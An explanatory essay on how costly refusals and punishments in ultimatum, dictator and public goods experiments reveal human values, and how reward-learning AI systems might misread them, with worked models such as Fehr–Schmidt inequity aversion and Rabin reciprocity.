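# Interpreting costly human refusals and punishments as evidence about values

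## Why a costly refusal can mean different things

A costly refusal is a decision to turn down or stop something at a loss to oneself. Suppose an experimenter gives someone 10 dollars to divide with a stranger, and that person offers 2. The stranger can accept the 2 dollars or refuse, which leaves both of them with nothing. A stranger who refuses evidently wanted something more than the 2 dollars, but we can't tell what from the refusal alone. Costly punishment, which means paying to reduce what someone else gets, is closely related. Economists and psychologists have studied both for more than forty years, mostly with small sums of money. Both now matter to artificial intelligence researchers too, because they build systems that estimate what people want from what they do.

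### Four games

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, they divide the money that way. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. When both players care only about their own money, and both know this, the responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest one.

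In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the responder cannot reject the split. A dictator who gives something away cannot be doing it for fear of rejection, so experimenters use the game to measure generosity that isn't strategic.

In the public goods game, several players each decide how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among everyone, including those who put in nothing. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each dollar contributed returns only 40 cents to the contributor, so each player earns more by holding back even though contributions increase the group's total. In the version with punishment, players can then pay a fee to fine someone else. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) reports that the typical fee-to-fine ratio is 1 to 3, meaning that a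 punisher pays $1 to make the target lose $3.

In third-party punishment, someone the wrong did not harm can pay to punish the wrongdoer. Claessens and colleagues ran games online with about 2,000 British and American participants. In one game, a player could steal 20 pence from another player, and an onlooker who had lost nothing could pay 10 pence to reduce the thief's money by 30 pence.

### What people usually do

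Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) published the first ultimatum experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Güth and Kocher (2013) recall its modest start in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*: a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists in September 1977 offered money for experiments, and Werner Güth received 1,000 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, report that proposers offered 37 per cent on average and that seven of the 21 offers were equal splits. When experienced players took part a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

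Thousands of later experiments have found the same pattern. Proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders almost always accept that much. Surveys differ a little on how often responders reject low offers, but the stranger who turned down 2 dollars of 10 did nothing unusual. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that about half of responders reject offers under 20 per cent. Güth and Kocher say acceptance rates approach zero quite quickly below that point. In *Money talks*, a small experiment, participants rejected offers of exactly 20 per cent 47 per cent of the time, and did so less often when the stakes were high (38 per cent) than when they were low (56 per cent).

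That behaviour is not universal. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), a paper about imitating members of small-scale societies with language models, collects field results from such societies. The Machiguenga of Peru offered a quarter of the sum on average and rejected fewer than 5 per cent of offers. The Tsimané rejected no offers, however low. The Hadza rejected 24 per cent of all offers and 43 per cent of those at or below a fifth of the sum. Offers also depend on how players get their roles. Güth and Kocher report that when Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles in the 1980s, equal splits almost disappeared and proposers offered about a third of the sum. An amount that one group treats as an insult can be an ordinary offer to another, which is a first hint that some refusals reflect shared rules as well as private tastes.

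### Three readings of the same act

One possible explanation for the refusal is a terminal preference, meaning that the stranger wants something for its own sake, whatever follows from it. Perhaps the stranger dislikes an outcome in which the other person gets 8 dollars and they get 2, and will give up 2 dollars to avoid it. The best-known preference of this kind is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, especially those in which one has less. Another is retribution, the desire for a wrongdoer to lose even if nobody learns of it and nothing changes as a result.

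The refusal could also be a strategic threat, meant to change how others treat the responder later. If the same two people play ten rounds and refusing the first offer raises later offers from 2 dollars to 5, the responder gives up 2 dollars in the first round and gains 3 extra in each of the next nine, for a net gain of 25 dollars. Someone who doesn't care about fairness could refuse for that reason. Zheng and colleagues describe simulations in which two artificial players take turns as proposer and responder and learn by trial and error from their own payoffs alone. When the players retain past experience and weigh future rewards heavily, responders become less likely to accept low offers. They lose some money at first but earn more in the long run because proposers have to raise their offers to get a deal. The simulations show that refusals of this kind can arise without any motive except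 money, but they don't measure how often people reason this way.

The third possibility is norm enforcement, in which the stranger refuses in order to uphold a rule that others are expected to share, roughly "people do not split windfalls eight to two". The only person who benefits may be whoever meets the proposer next.

Each of these readings covers several related motives. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, list spite, reciprocity, inequity aversion, fairness, anger and frustration among the explanations that earlier authors have proposed for rejections. There is also evidence that different types of people refuse the same offers. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) points out that if a dislike of inequality were the only reason for rejecting low offers, the people who reject them should also give money away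 as dictators. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe fitted a model of preferences to existing experimental data and used it to predict play in the ultimatum and dictator games. In their version with three types of people, two types reject positive offers, but one of these gives nothing as dictator while the other gives a substantial share. A desire for equality could perhaps explain the generous type, but it is a poor explanation for the type that keeps everything.

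The standard games cannot show which motive is behind a choice, because they don't test the motives separately. As Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) point out in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, punishment usually both hurts the target and informs them that they broke a rule, so a person who wants revenge and a person who wants better behaviour will both pay for it. Likewise, someone who has dealt with a cheat has usually both suffered a loss and ended up poorer than the cheat.

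The readings predict different choices once the situation changes. For example, the responder might be able to refuse in secret. A refusal would still cancel both shares, but nobody else would ever learn of it. The proposer would see only that the money did not arrive, as might happen through a technical fault.

| Situation | Terminal preference | Strategic threat | Norm enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
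| The two will meet again, and the proposer sees the refusal | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| They will never meet again and no one else hears of it, but the proposer sees the refusal | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Secret offer | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| The unfair split hurts someone else, and an onlooker can pay to punish it | Pay only if the preference covers other people's shares | Do not pay | Pay |

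These predictions are for pure types, and real people don't fit them neatly. Someone who has deeply absorbed a norm may refuse even the secret offer, because they now want to follow the norm for its own sake. People may also bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where they usually meet the same people again. Still, refusal rates depend on the structure of the situation. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, participants rejected 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but 6.5 per cent in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps their share even after a rejection.

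### How a learning system reads a choice

Reward learning means estimating from a person's behaviour the goals an AI system should pursue. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that many forms of it share one structure. The system treats what the person did as a choice from a set of options and infers which goals would make that choice sensible. This covers demonstrations and comparisons. It also covers switching a robot off, since the person could have let it carry on.

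Nobody chooses perfectly, so the system needs a model of imperfect choice. The usual assumption is noisy-rational choice: people choose better options more often, but not always. In symbols,

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each option is its exp(β × value) divided by the sum of exp(β × value) over all options. β (beta) measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, and traces the core of its justification to work by R. Duncan Luce in 1959. The key assumption is that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. This assumption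 fails when options are near-duplicates. For example, if a responder is indifferent between accepting and refusing, the formula gives a refusal probability of one half, but adding a second "refuse" button that does the same thing as the first raises that probability to two thirds.

If the stranger cares only about the money on the table, accepting is worth 2 and refusing is worth 0. With values in dollars and β = 1, the formula gives a probability of refusal of 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12 per cent. A higher β lowers this probability and a lower β raises it, but it stays below one half for any β above zero. Noise in the choices of people who care only about money therefore cannot produce a population that rejects most offers of a given positive size. Güth and Kocher also conclude from the data that mistakes cannot account for the very high rejection rates of substantial but unfair offers, even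 if people make mistakes more often when those mistakes lose them less money.

Now suppose that the stranger has one of the three motives above, and that in each case the motive is worth 3 dollars to them. Refusing is then better than accepting by 1 dollar, and the formula gives a refusal probability of about 73 per cent. The system can weigh the explanations with Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for revising beliefs:

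P(explanation | refusal) ∝ P(refusal | explanation) × P(explanation)

The updated probability of each explanation is its prior probability multiplied by how strongly it predicted the refusal, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If "money only", terminal preference, strategic threat and norm enforcement each start at 25 per cent, one refusal lowers "money only" to about 5 per cent and raises each of the other three to about 32 per cent. A second refusal in the same setting lowers "money only" to below 1 per cent. The other three remain equally probable, and would even after a thousand refusals, because they all predicted each refusal equally well.

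A single secret offer separates the explanations better than the thousand repetitions. Under a terminal preference the chance of refusal is still 73 per cent, while under a strategic threat or norm enforcement refusing loses its extra 3 dollars of value and the chance falls to 12 per cent. If the system has seen only one ordinary refusal and then sees the stranger refuse in secret as well, the probability of a terminal preference rises to about 74 per cent. If the stranger accepts, it falls to about 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in general evidence separates two explanations only where they predict different behaviour.

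This works only if the system considers the right explanations. If money is the only motive it considers, it has to attribute the stranger's refusals to a low β, and so concludes that the stranger is erratic. It will then discount everything else the stranger does. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in training language models on human ratings, where a fixed β treats departures from the model of human choice as uniform noise even when they are systematic.

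The choice set, meaning the options a system assumes the person was choosing between, can mislead it in the same way. The system may think the stranger chose between 2 dollars and nothing, when the stranger expected that accepting would lead to more low offers and refusing would lead to better ones. Jeon and colleagues warn that when a system has to guess the choice set, a wrong guess can spoil its estimate of what the person wants.

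### Copying the refusal without the reason

The simplest way to learn from people is to imitate them. Engineers call this behaviour cloning, in which the system learns which action the person took in which situation and repeats it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system tries to infer the reward behind the actions and then uses it to work out what to do. The second method is supposed to carry over better to new situations, but the textbook also notes that several different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) adds that rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new environment, and that the demonstrations are not enough to determine which reward to follow.

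Refusals are especially easy to misread because they are often partly messages. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) observe in *Supervised Reward Inference* that people act to communicate their goals as well as to achieve them. If a refusal is a message, most of its value lies in what the other party does next. A system that scores only the immediate outcome misses this value, so a person who refuses 2 dollars appears to prefer getting nothing.

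Consider an assistant that sells second-hand goods for its owner. It has watched the owner refuse a dealer's low price for a bicycle three times. Then a buyer who is leaving the country tomorrow offers the same price for a similar bicycle, and no one else is interested. An assistant that copies the owner refuses. That is right if the owner cannot bear to sell at such a price. If the owner was only training the dealer to offer more, the assistant has lost a sale for no benefit, since refusing this buyer cannot improve a later deal. If the owner was defending a rule about fair prices, the refusals are also evidence that the assistant should not make insulting offers when it buys things for the owner, which it would not learn by simply copying the refusals.

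## First step: record what was given up, what it did and who could see it

The assistant in the bicycle example had a record of the dealer's price and the owner's answer from each of three exchanges, but not of whether another buyer was waiting, whether the owner expected to deal with the dealer again, or whether the owner had misread the offer. Any of these would change what the refusals are evidence of, and all are easier to note at the time than to reconstruct later.

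| What to record | A stranger refuses 2 dollars of 10 | An owner refuses a low price for a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Accept or refuse | Sell, haggle, wait for another buyer, keep the bicycle |
| Price paid | 2 dollars | The dealer's price minus the value of the best alternative |
| Effect on the other party | The proposer loses 8 dollars | The dealer loses the profit on a resale |
| Fee-to-fine ratio | 1 to 4 | Unknown without the dealer's profit |
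| Who learns of it | The proposer and the experimenter | The dealer, perhaps other dealers |
| Further meetings | None | Likely |
| Understanding | Did the stranger know that refusing cancels both shares? | Did the owner know what such bicycles sell for? |

A refusal that looks costly can give up almost nothing. If a dealer offers 60 dollars for a bicycle and a neighbour will pay the same, the owner loses at most a little time by refusing the dealer. If nobody else wants the bicycle and keeping it is worth 20 dollars to the owner, the same refusal costs 40 dollars.

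In the ultimatum game, the fee-to-fine ratio changes with the offer. Refusing 2 dollars out of 10 costs the proposer 4 dollars for each dollar the responder gives up, while refusing 4 dollars costs the proposer only 1.50 per dollar. Refusal is therefore cheapest and most damaging when the offer is least fair, so a responder who rejects only low offers may be reacting to the unfairness, the price, or both. Games with a separate punishment stage avoid this problem because the experimenter can set the price independently of the offence.

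### The price as a lower bound

Suppose someone pays 10p to remove 30p from a thief. If the payer understood the choice, the removal and its effects were together worth at least 10p to them. Those effects include the thief's loss, the thief learning that someone objected, the payer's reputation and any better behaviour later on. The 10p is a minimum for the total value and doesn't show how much each effect contributed. The 30p doesn't measure how much the payer cared either, because the experimenter chose that amount.

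The floor is compatible with having no taste for punishing at all. Let the payer be the victim, who will meet the thief again and stands to lose 20p each time. If the fine has a 20 per cent chance of preventing that loss at each later meeting, it saves the victim 0.2 × 20p = 4p per meeting on average. Two later meetings bring in 8p, which is less than the fee. Three bring in 12p, and the fine has paid for itself. In general, punishment pays in money alone when

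n × q × L ≥ fee

where n is the number of later meetings, q the chance of preventing the loss at each one, and L the size of the loss.

The same calculation shows how much of the payment other motives must explain. With one later meeting, the victim can expect to save 4p, so other motives must account for at least 6p of the 10p. They must account for all 10p if there are no later meetings and nobody else is watching whose behaviour might change. The calculation depends on what the victim believes, because a victim who wrongly expects three more meetings has just as good a reason to pay as one who is right.

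Declining to pay sets a ceiling on the total, just as paying sets a floor. If someone pays 10p but won't pay 15p, the total for them is between the two. People choose imperfectly, so someone for whom the total is 8p will sometimes pay 10p anyway. A single payment is therefore only weak evidence for the floor, and repeated payments are much stronger evidence.

### How punishment responds to its price

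Experimenters have varied the price of punishment to find out whether punishers consider it at all. In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2003) compare two accounts. On one, people who have been cheated are so angry that they punish without considering the cost. On the other, the wish to punish is a preference like any other, and people punish less when punishing costs more.

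Their 216 participants played five rounds of the public goods game with punishment in groups of three, and no two participants met more than once. The price of punishing changed at random from round to round. When punishment was free, people removed an average of just over 3 experimental dollars from each other group member. They removed just under 2 dollars when the price was 5 cents per dollar removed, about 0.49 at 60 cents, and about 0.38 at $1.20. So people do weigh the price on average, but not all in the same way. A statistical model sorted participants into three types: 31 per cent almost never punished, 47 per cent responded both to the price and to how little the target had contributed, and 22 per cent punished heavily whatever the target had done, though they too punished less at higher prices.

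When punishment was free in the experiment, the price gave no useful lower bound on its value to the punisher, but people still punished mostly low contributors. Their choice of target was informative, which is a reason to record the available options as well as the price. At a price of $1.20, punishers lost more than the $1 they took from the target. Participants still punished in 23 of 144 decisions at that price, and in 17 of those the target had contributed no more than the punisher. Inequity aversion cannot explain those 17 decisions, because paying $1.20 to remove $1 left the punisher further behind the target, or behind someone they had been level with. The 23 decisions came from only 14 people, so they show that some people punish at this price but are weak evidence of how common such people are.

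In *The demand for punishment*, Carpenter (2006) raised the price further, using prices from a quarter of a unit to 4 units for each unit removed. After controlling for how much the target and the punisher had each contributed, he found that a 1 per cent rise in price reduced punishment by 0.79 per cent. Again, different kinds of people responded differently. The reduction was 1.03 per cent among free riders who punished other free riders and 0.34 per cent among cooperators who punished free riders. Carpenter interprets the cooperators as following a norm with little regard to what it costs them. The statistical evidence for the difference is fairly weak, and a deep enough grudge would produce the same indifference to price.

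Carpenter's experiment with 72 students also shows why the record should include the chance of meeting again. He reshuffled the groups at random each round to discourage strategic punishment. But with about 12 people in a session and four in a group, any two had a 3 in 11 chance of being grouped together in a given round. Over the 14 rounds after the first, they could expect to meet nearly four times, enough for a fine to pay for itself in the example above. Punishment had no detectable effect on what its targets contributed next, yet players kept paying to punish. This is evidence against a strategic motive in the later rounds, when players had had time to notice the lack of effect, but it is weaker evidence for the early rounds.

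If people refuse or fine less as the cost rises, most of them are not acting from anger that ignores cost. This falling demand curve does not show which of the three readings of a refusal or a fine is right, because people making a threat also respond to its cost. A victim who expects to save 12p by making one will pay 10p for it but not 15p.

### When the stakes are very high

When the stakes of an ultimatum game rise, refusing the same proportional split costs responders more money. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, tested this in the Slovak Republic with sums worth about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours of wages. Each participant played ten games against different anonymous opponents. Responders rejected 25.6 per cent of offers below half at the lowest stakes, 16.0 per cent at the middle level and 13.6 per cent at the highest.

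The effect was strongest for offers that were unequal but not outrageous. Slonim and Roth's fitted model predicts that the rejection rate for a 25 per cent offer falls from 78 per cent at low stakes to 33 per cent at high stakes. For a 5 per cent offer, it falls only from 99 to 94 per cent. At the highest stakes, three out of 22 responders turned down a 40 per cent offer, and each gave up 600 crowns, or about 25 hours' wages.

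Earlier experiments had mostly found no effect of stakes. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, offered Indonesian participants up to three times their average monthly expenditure and found responders as willing to reject a given percentage as at low stakes. Slonim and Roth also detected no effect in their own first round, because most offers are close to an equal split, which almost everyone accepts at any stakes, so one round contains few decisions that could reveal a difference. When they simulated data with the effect built in, a test on the first round alone detected it less than one time in twenty.

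Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, used much larger sums and designed the game to elicit low offers, which had been scarce. They found that rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose. According to a summary of the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), the experiment took place in Indian villages, and the stakes varied by a factor of 1,000, up to about a year's income. At the highest stakes, responders rejected one offer in 24. At the next level down, about a month's income, they still rejected more than a quarter. With only 24 offers at the highest stakes, the true rejection rate could be anything from near zero to about a fifth.

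The conclusions we can draw about the value behind a refusal depend on how that value grows with the stakes. Suppose refusing an eight-to-two split is worth 3 dollars to one responder, however large the sum. This person refuses 2 dollars of 10 but accepts 20 dollars of 100. Another responder, for whom refusing is worth 30 per cent of the total, refuses both. Slonim and Roth likewise note that higher stakes need not reduce rejections if the satisfaction of punishing rises at least as fast as the value of the money.

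When people refuse less often as the stakes rise, this shows that, for many of them, the value of refusing grows more slowly than the value of the money. It doesn't show that refusing had no value to them, or that its value vanished at high stakes. The first responder's objection to the split was worth 3 dollars throughout, but a learning system that saw only the accepted 20 dollars could conclude only that it was worth less than 20. The drop in refusals also doesn't show people's motives, since a threat meant to improve small future deals isn't worth a year's income either. A villager who accepts a fifth of a year's income may resent the split intensely but need the money more. It therefore helps to record the amount given up in hours of wages or as a share of what the person has, as well as in cash.

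### Mistakes and misunderstandings

All of this assumes that people meant to do what they did. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, argue that the payoffs of the ultimatum game make responders more prone to noisy choices than proposers. Mistakenly refusing 50 cents out of $10 costs the responder only 50 cents, while the proposer loses $9.50. Careless refusals are less likely when more money is at stake, and it would be hard to dismiss the refusal of 25 hours' wages as a slip. But people may still misunderstand the rules, and a responder who believes that refusing leads to a second, better offer will deliberately refuse large sums.

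The strategy method, a popular way of collecting answers, creates more opportunities for confusion. Responders say in advance whether they would accept each possible offer, and the experimenter then applies the answer that matches the real one. This shows how they would respond to low offers that proposers rarely make, but it also turns one concrete decision into a list of hypothetical ones. Someone who mistakes the listed offers for the amounts the proposer keeps will accept 2 dollars and reject 8, and anyone who looks only at the answer for 8 will see a very costly refusal.

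The simplest screen is to check first that participants understand the game. Anderson and Putterman had participants calculate the payoffs in practice problems after each part of the instructions. It also helps to ask whether participants expect to meet the other player again, because if they wrongly believe they will, a strategic act can look like a taste for punishing.

A second check is whether a person's answers are consistent. Someone who accepts 3 dollars would normally accept 4 as well. Güth and Kocher report that most responders are consistent in this way, though experiments regularly find a few who reject offers of more than half. Some may be confused. Others may dislike coming out ahead or feel uneasy about an unexplained gift, so it is better to flag such answers and ask about them than to delete them. Many experimenters avoid the issue by asking only for the smallest offer a person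 would accept. That question assumes consistency, so even confused people's answers will look consistent.

An experimenter can also include a choice that people have almost no reason to make, such as paying 10p in private to remove nothing from anyone. The share of people who pay gives a rough idea of how many of the other payments are errors.

### The relationship between the parties

An act can involve effort and awkwardness as well as money. Turning down a lift from a close friend or a manager may take the same effort, but the two refusals aren't equally awkward, and people take this into account when they interpret each other's behavior. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes.

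Their participants read short stories in which two people might share some food, such as a burrito. The pair's relationship ranged from very formal to very intimate. The two people then either walked away, fetched a knife to divide the food, or took bites from the same piece. Participants rated how much the two would like the food, before and after learning what they did. In one experiment (481 people), the story made clear how hard it would be to share without contact, for example by mentioning whether a knife was nearby. In another (237 people), participants had to infer this too.

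In both experiments sharing was stronger evidence of wanting the food when the relationship was formal, and declining was stronger evidence of not wanting it when the relationship was intimate. Chen and colleagues explain this with a model in which an act has two costs, physical effort and social discomfort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how much the act exposes the two people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. Accepting the discomfort puts a lower bound on what the act is worth to someone, and declining puts an upper bound on it. Suppose sharing a burrito has a risk of 4, γ is 1 and effort is negligible. The discomfort is then 3.6 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1 and 0.4 for close friends at 0.9. If the colleagues share, the food must be worth at least 3.6 to them, but if the friends share, it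 need only be worth 0.4. If the friends decline, the food must be worth less than 0.4 to them, whereas colleagues who decline might still value it at almost 3.6.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the average ratings. Without the discomfort term, its predictions barely differed between relationships. When participants did not know whether a knife was available, they also used the relationship to guess. If two people on formal terms bit into the same burrito, participants tended to infer that a knife was hard to get.

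The experiments examine how observers interpret stories set in the United States about two people acting together. They don't test whether the observers are right, and they don't involve punishment. Still, an assistant that sees its owner accept a poor price from a brother-in-law and refuse the same price from a dealer would be wrong to assume the two offers were equally easy to refuse.

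## Refusal as a preference about outcomes and intentions

The money a responder gives up by refusing is a lower bound on what refusing is worth to them. If they want something for its own sake, it might be a more equal result, a loss for someone who treated them badly, or simply a loss for the other person. Economists have expressed these preferences as formulas that predict when the same responder will refuse again.

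### Inequity aversion as a formula

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed the best-known formula. For two people it is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here U is how good the outcome is for the person, x is their own money and y is the other player's. The expression max(y − x, 0) is how far the other player is ahead, or zero if they are not. The envy weight α (alpha) is how much U falls for each dollar the person is behind, and the guilt weight β (beta, unrelated to the β for consistency of choice) is how much U falls for each dollar they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, and that it is at least 0 and below 1. They exclude a β of 1 because they find it implausible that someone would throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead. They set no upper limit on α.

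The rule for refusing follows in a few steps. Let the responder's share of the sum be s, which is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s. Accepting is therefore worth s − α(1 − 2s), and refusing is worth 0 because both players get nothing. The responder refuses when s < α(1 − 2s), which rearranges to

s < α / (1 + 2α)

Someone who rejects 20 per cent must have an α above 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. Someone who accepts 30 per cent must have an α below 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. A person who does both has an α between these values. Rejecting 40 per cent requires an α above 2, because the responder gives up a lot of money to remove a small gap. The rejection threshold never reaches one half, however large α is.

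A person's choices as a dictator reveal something about β, while their responses to offers that leave them behind do not. Under the formula, a dictator with a β above 0.5 splits the money equally and one with a β below 0.5 keeps it all. A high α with a low β therefore describes people who reject low offers but give nothing as dictators, because they dislike being behind but don't much mind being ahead.

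The formula also predicts that stakes don't affect refusals, because multiplying both payoffs by ten multiplies U by ten. Slonim and Roth found that refusals fell as stakes rose, so an α estimated from small sums will predict too many refusals of large ones.

Estimating α also requires knowing what the person regards as equal. Fehr and Schmidt argue that an equal split is the natural benchmark in the laboratory because participants arrive as equals and get their roles at random. Outside the laboratory, the benchmark is harder to find. Suppose a dealer offers 60 dollars for a bicycle worth 20 to its owner, who would gain 40 by selling. If the dealer can resell the bicycle for 100, the dealer also gains 40, and envy can't explain a refusal. If the resale price is 160, the dealer gains 100, and refusing implies an α above 40/60, or about 0.67. An assistant that doesn't know what the bicycle's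 owner believes about the resale price can't tell these cases apart.

Acceptances can mislead as well. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in which one proposer made an offer to several responders, and chance decided which of those who accepted would get it. By the fifth and final round, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. They may still have cared about inequality, because if someone else is going to accept, refusing gives up the chance of a share without reducing the proposer's lead. Accepting a low offer when many responders compete is therefore weak evidence of a low α.

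### The same offer with different alternatives

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, only the final amounts matter. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this by keeping an offer fixed and changing what else the proposer could have offered. In each of four small ultimatum games, the proposer chose between 8/2 (8 for the proposer, 2 for the responder) and one alternative. The 45 responders said in advance which offers they would accept. Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2007), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, give the counts:

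- When the alternative was 5/5, 20 responders (44 per cent) rejected 8/2.
- When it was 2/8, which would have put the proposer behind, 12 (27 per cent) rejected it.
- When it was another 8/2, so that the proposer had no real choice, 8 (18 per cent) rejected it.
- When it was 10/0, 4 (9 per cent) rejected it.

Accepting 8/2 is worth 2 − 6α in all four games, so each person should have given the same answer every time. A learning system trained only on the first game would estimate that 44 per cent of these people had an α above 0.33, while one trained only on the last would estimate 9 per cent. The cost of refusing can't explain the difference either, since refusing always cost the responder 2 and the proposer 8. But outcomes did matter to some people, because 8 of the 45 refused even when the proposer had no other offer to make.

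Responders also care about what the proposer knew. *Experimental Evidence and New Theories* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) describes an experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser in which players divided 100 chips. In one version each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so equal earnings required giving the responder 75 chips. Responders rejected offers with unequal earnings much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in chip values.

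A record of a refusal should include both sides' options and knowledge. A dealer who could easily pay more and a shop assistant bound by a price list may both offer 60 dollars for a bicycle, but its owner may resent only the dealer's offer.

### Modelling kindness

Matthew Rabin's model of 1993 puts intentions into the formula. People in it want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, a motive known as intention-based reciprocity. The model measures the proposer's kindness by comparing the offer with what the proposer could have given:

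kindness = (amount given − midpoint) / (most possible − least possible)

The midpoint lies halfway between the most and the least that the proposer could have given, leaving aside options that are worse for everyone. The responder then values an action at

own money + kindness received × (1 + kindness returned)

When the kindness received is negative, the responder gains by returning as little kindness as possible. If the alternative to 8/2 is 5/5, the midpoint is 3.5 and the kindness received is (2 − 3.5)/3 = −0.5. Accepting returns a kindness of 0 and refusing returns −1. With money measured in tens of dollars, accepting is worth 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and refusing is worth 0, so the responder refuses. If the alternative is 10/0, the midpoint is 1 and the same offer has a kindness of +0.5. Accepting is then worth 0.7 and refusing is still worth 0, so the responder accepts.

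The example also shows a flaw that Fehr and Schmidt point out in their survey. If we measure the money in single dollars, accepting in the first case is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the responder accepts. Changing the unit changes the prediction because kindness, unlike money, has no unit. To apply the model, one has to add and estimate a weight for how much a person cares about kindness relative to money.

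In Rabin's model, the responder also has to judge what the proposer expected them to do, and the proposer has to anticipate that judgement. The model often allows one outcome in which both players are kind and another in which both are hostile, each sustained by their expectations of each other. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their own formula partly because models that include them are much harder to apply.

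Rabin's measure also fails to match the results of all four small games. It gives an 8/2 offer a kindness of −0.5 whether the alternative is 2/8 or 5/5, but far fewer responders refused the offer when the alternative was 2/8. When the proposer has no choice, kindness is zero and nobody should refuse, but eight people did.

Later models tried to fix this. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure unkindness as the distance in money between the offer and the midpoint. Falk and Fischbacher multiply the gap between the two players' payoffs by an intention factor, which is 1 if the proposer could have offered more without getting less than the responder, smaller if offering more would have left the proposer with less than the responder, and smallest if no better offer existed.

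Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer (2024), in *Reciprocity models revisited*, tested both ideas on 427 responders in Hamburg, using twelve small ultimatum games that all included the 8/2 offer. Seven of the games are enough to show the pattern:

| What else the proposer could have offered | Distance from midpoint | Intention factor | Responders rejecting 8/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/1 | +0.5 | Lowest | 32% |
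| Nothing else | 0 | Lowest | 36% |
| 3/7 | −2.5 | At least one third | 48% |
| 10/0, 9/1 or 5/5 | −0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 7/3 | −0.5 | 1 | 55% |
| 5/5 | −1.5 | 1 | 57% |
| 7/3, 6/4 or 5/5 | −1.5 | 1 | 62% |

The 3/7 alternative produced fewer refusals than 5/5, although it should have produced the most if distance from the midpoint were the right measure. The intention factor does better in games with two options but fails in games with four, where it predicts the same refusal rate in every game because the proposer could always have offered 5/5 or 6/4. About 60 per cent of responders refused 8/2 when 7/3 was also available, compared with about half when 10/0 and 9/1 were, apparently because the worse options made 8/2 look less mean.

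Hinz and colleagues suggest comparing the offer with the middle of the available offers and keeping a separate factor for intention. This approach reproduces the pattern, but they devised it after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new games.

Refusing also cost very little in this experiment, at most about 3 cents on average. The 2 units at stake were worth 4 euros, but the experimenters paid only about one responder in ten, and only for one of the twelve games. This may be why 36 per cent refused even when the proposer had no choice, twice the rate in the earlier experiment. The comparisons between games are more reliable than the refusal rates themselves, because refusing was equally cheap in every game.

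### Equality, retribution and spite

A refusal of 8/2 can come from a wish for equality, from retribution, or from spite, which means wanting another person to have less, whatever they have done and whoever is ahead. The simplest formula for spite, a special case of a model by David Levine, is U = x + a × y, where a negative a means the person dislikes the other's gains. Accepting 8/2 is then worth 2 + 8a, so someone with an a below −0.25 refuses. The refusal is therefore consistent with an α above 0.33, an a below −0.25, or a strong enough wish to return unkindness.

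One way to see the difference is to ask how much of the proposer's money each kind of responder would remove if the 8/2 split stood and removing the money were free.

| What the responder wants | How much they remove | If the proposer had no choice | If their own share rises to 8 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 6, leaving both with 2 | Still 6 | They are satisfied |
| Retribution | As much as the wrong seems to deserve | Nothing | They still want the proposer to lose |
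| Spite | All 8 | All 8 | They still remove all 8 |

One person can have all three wishes to different degrees.

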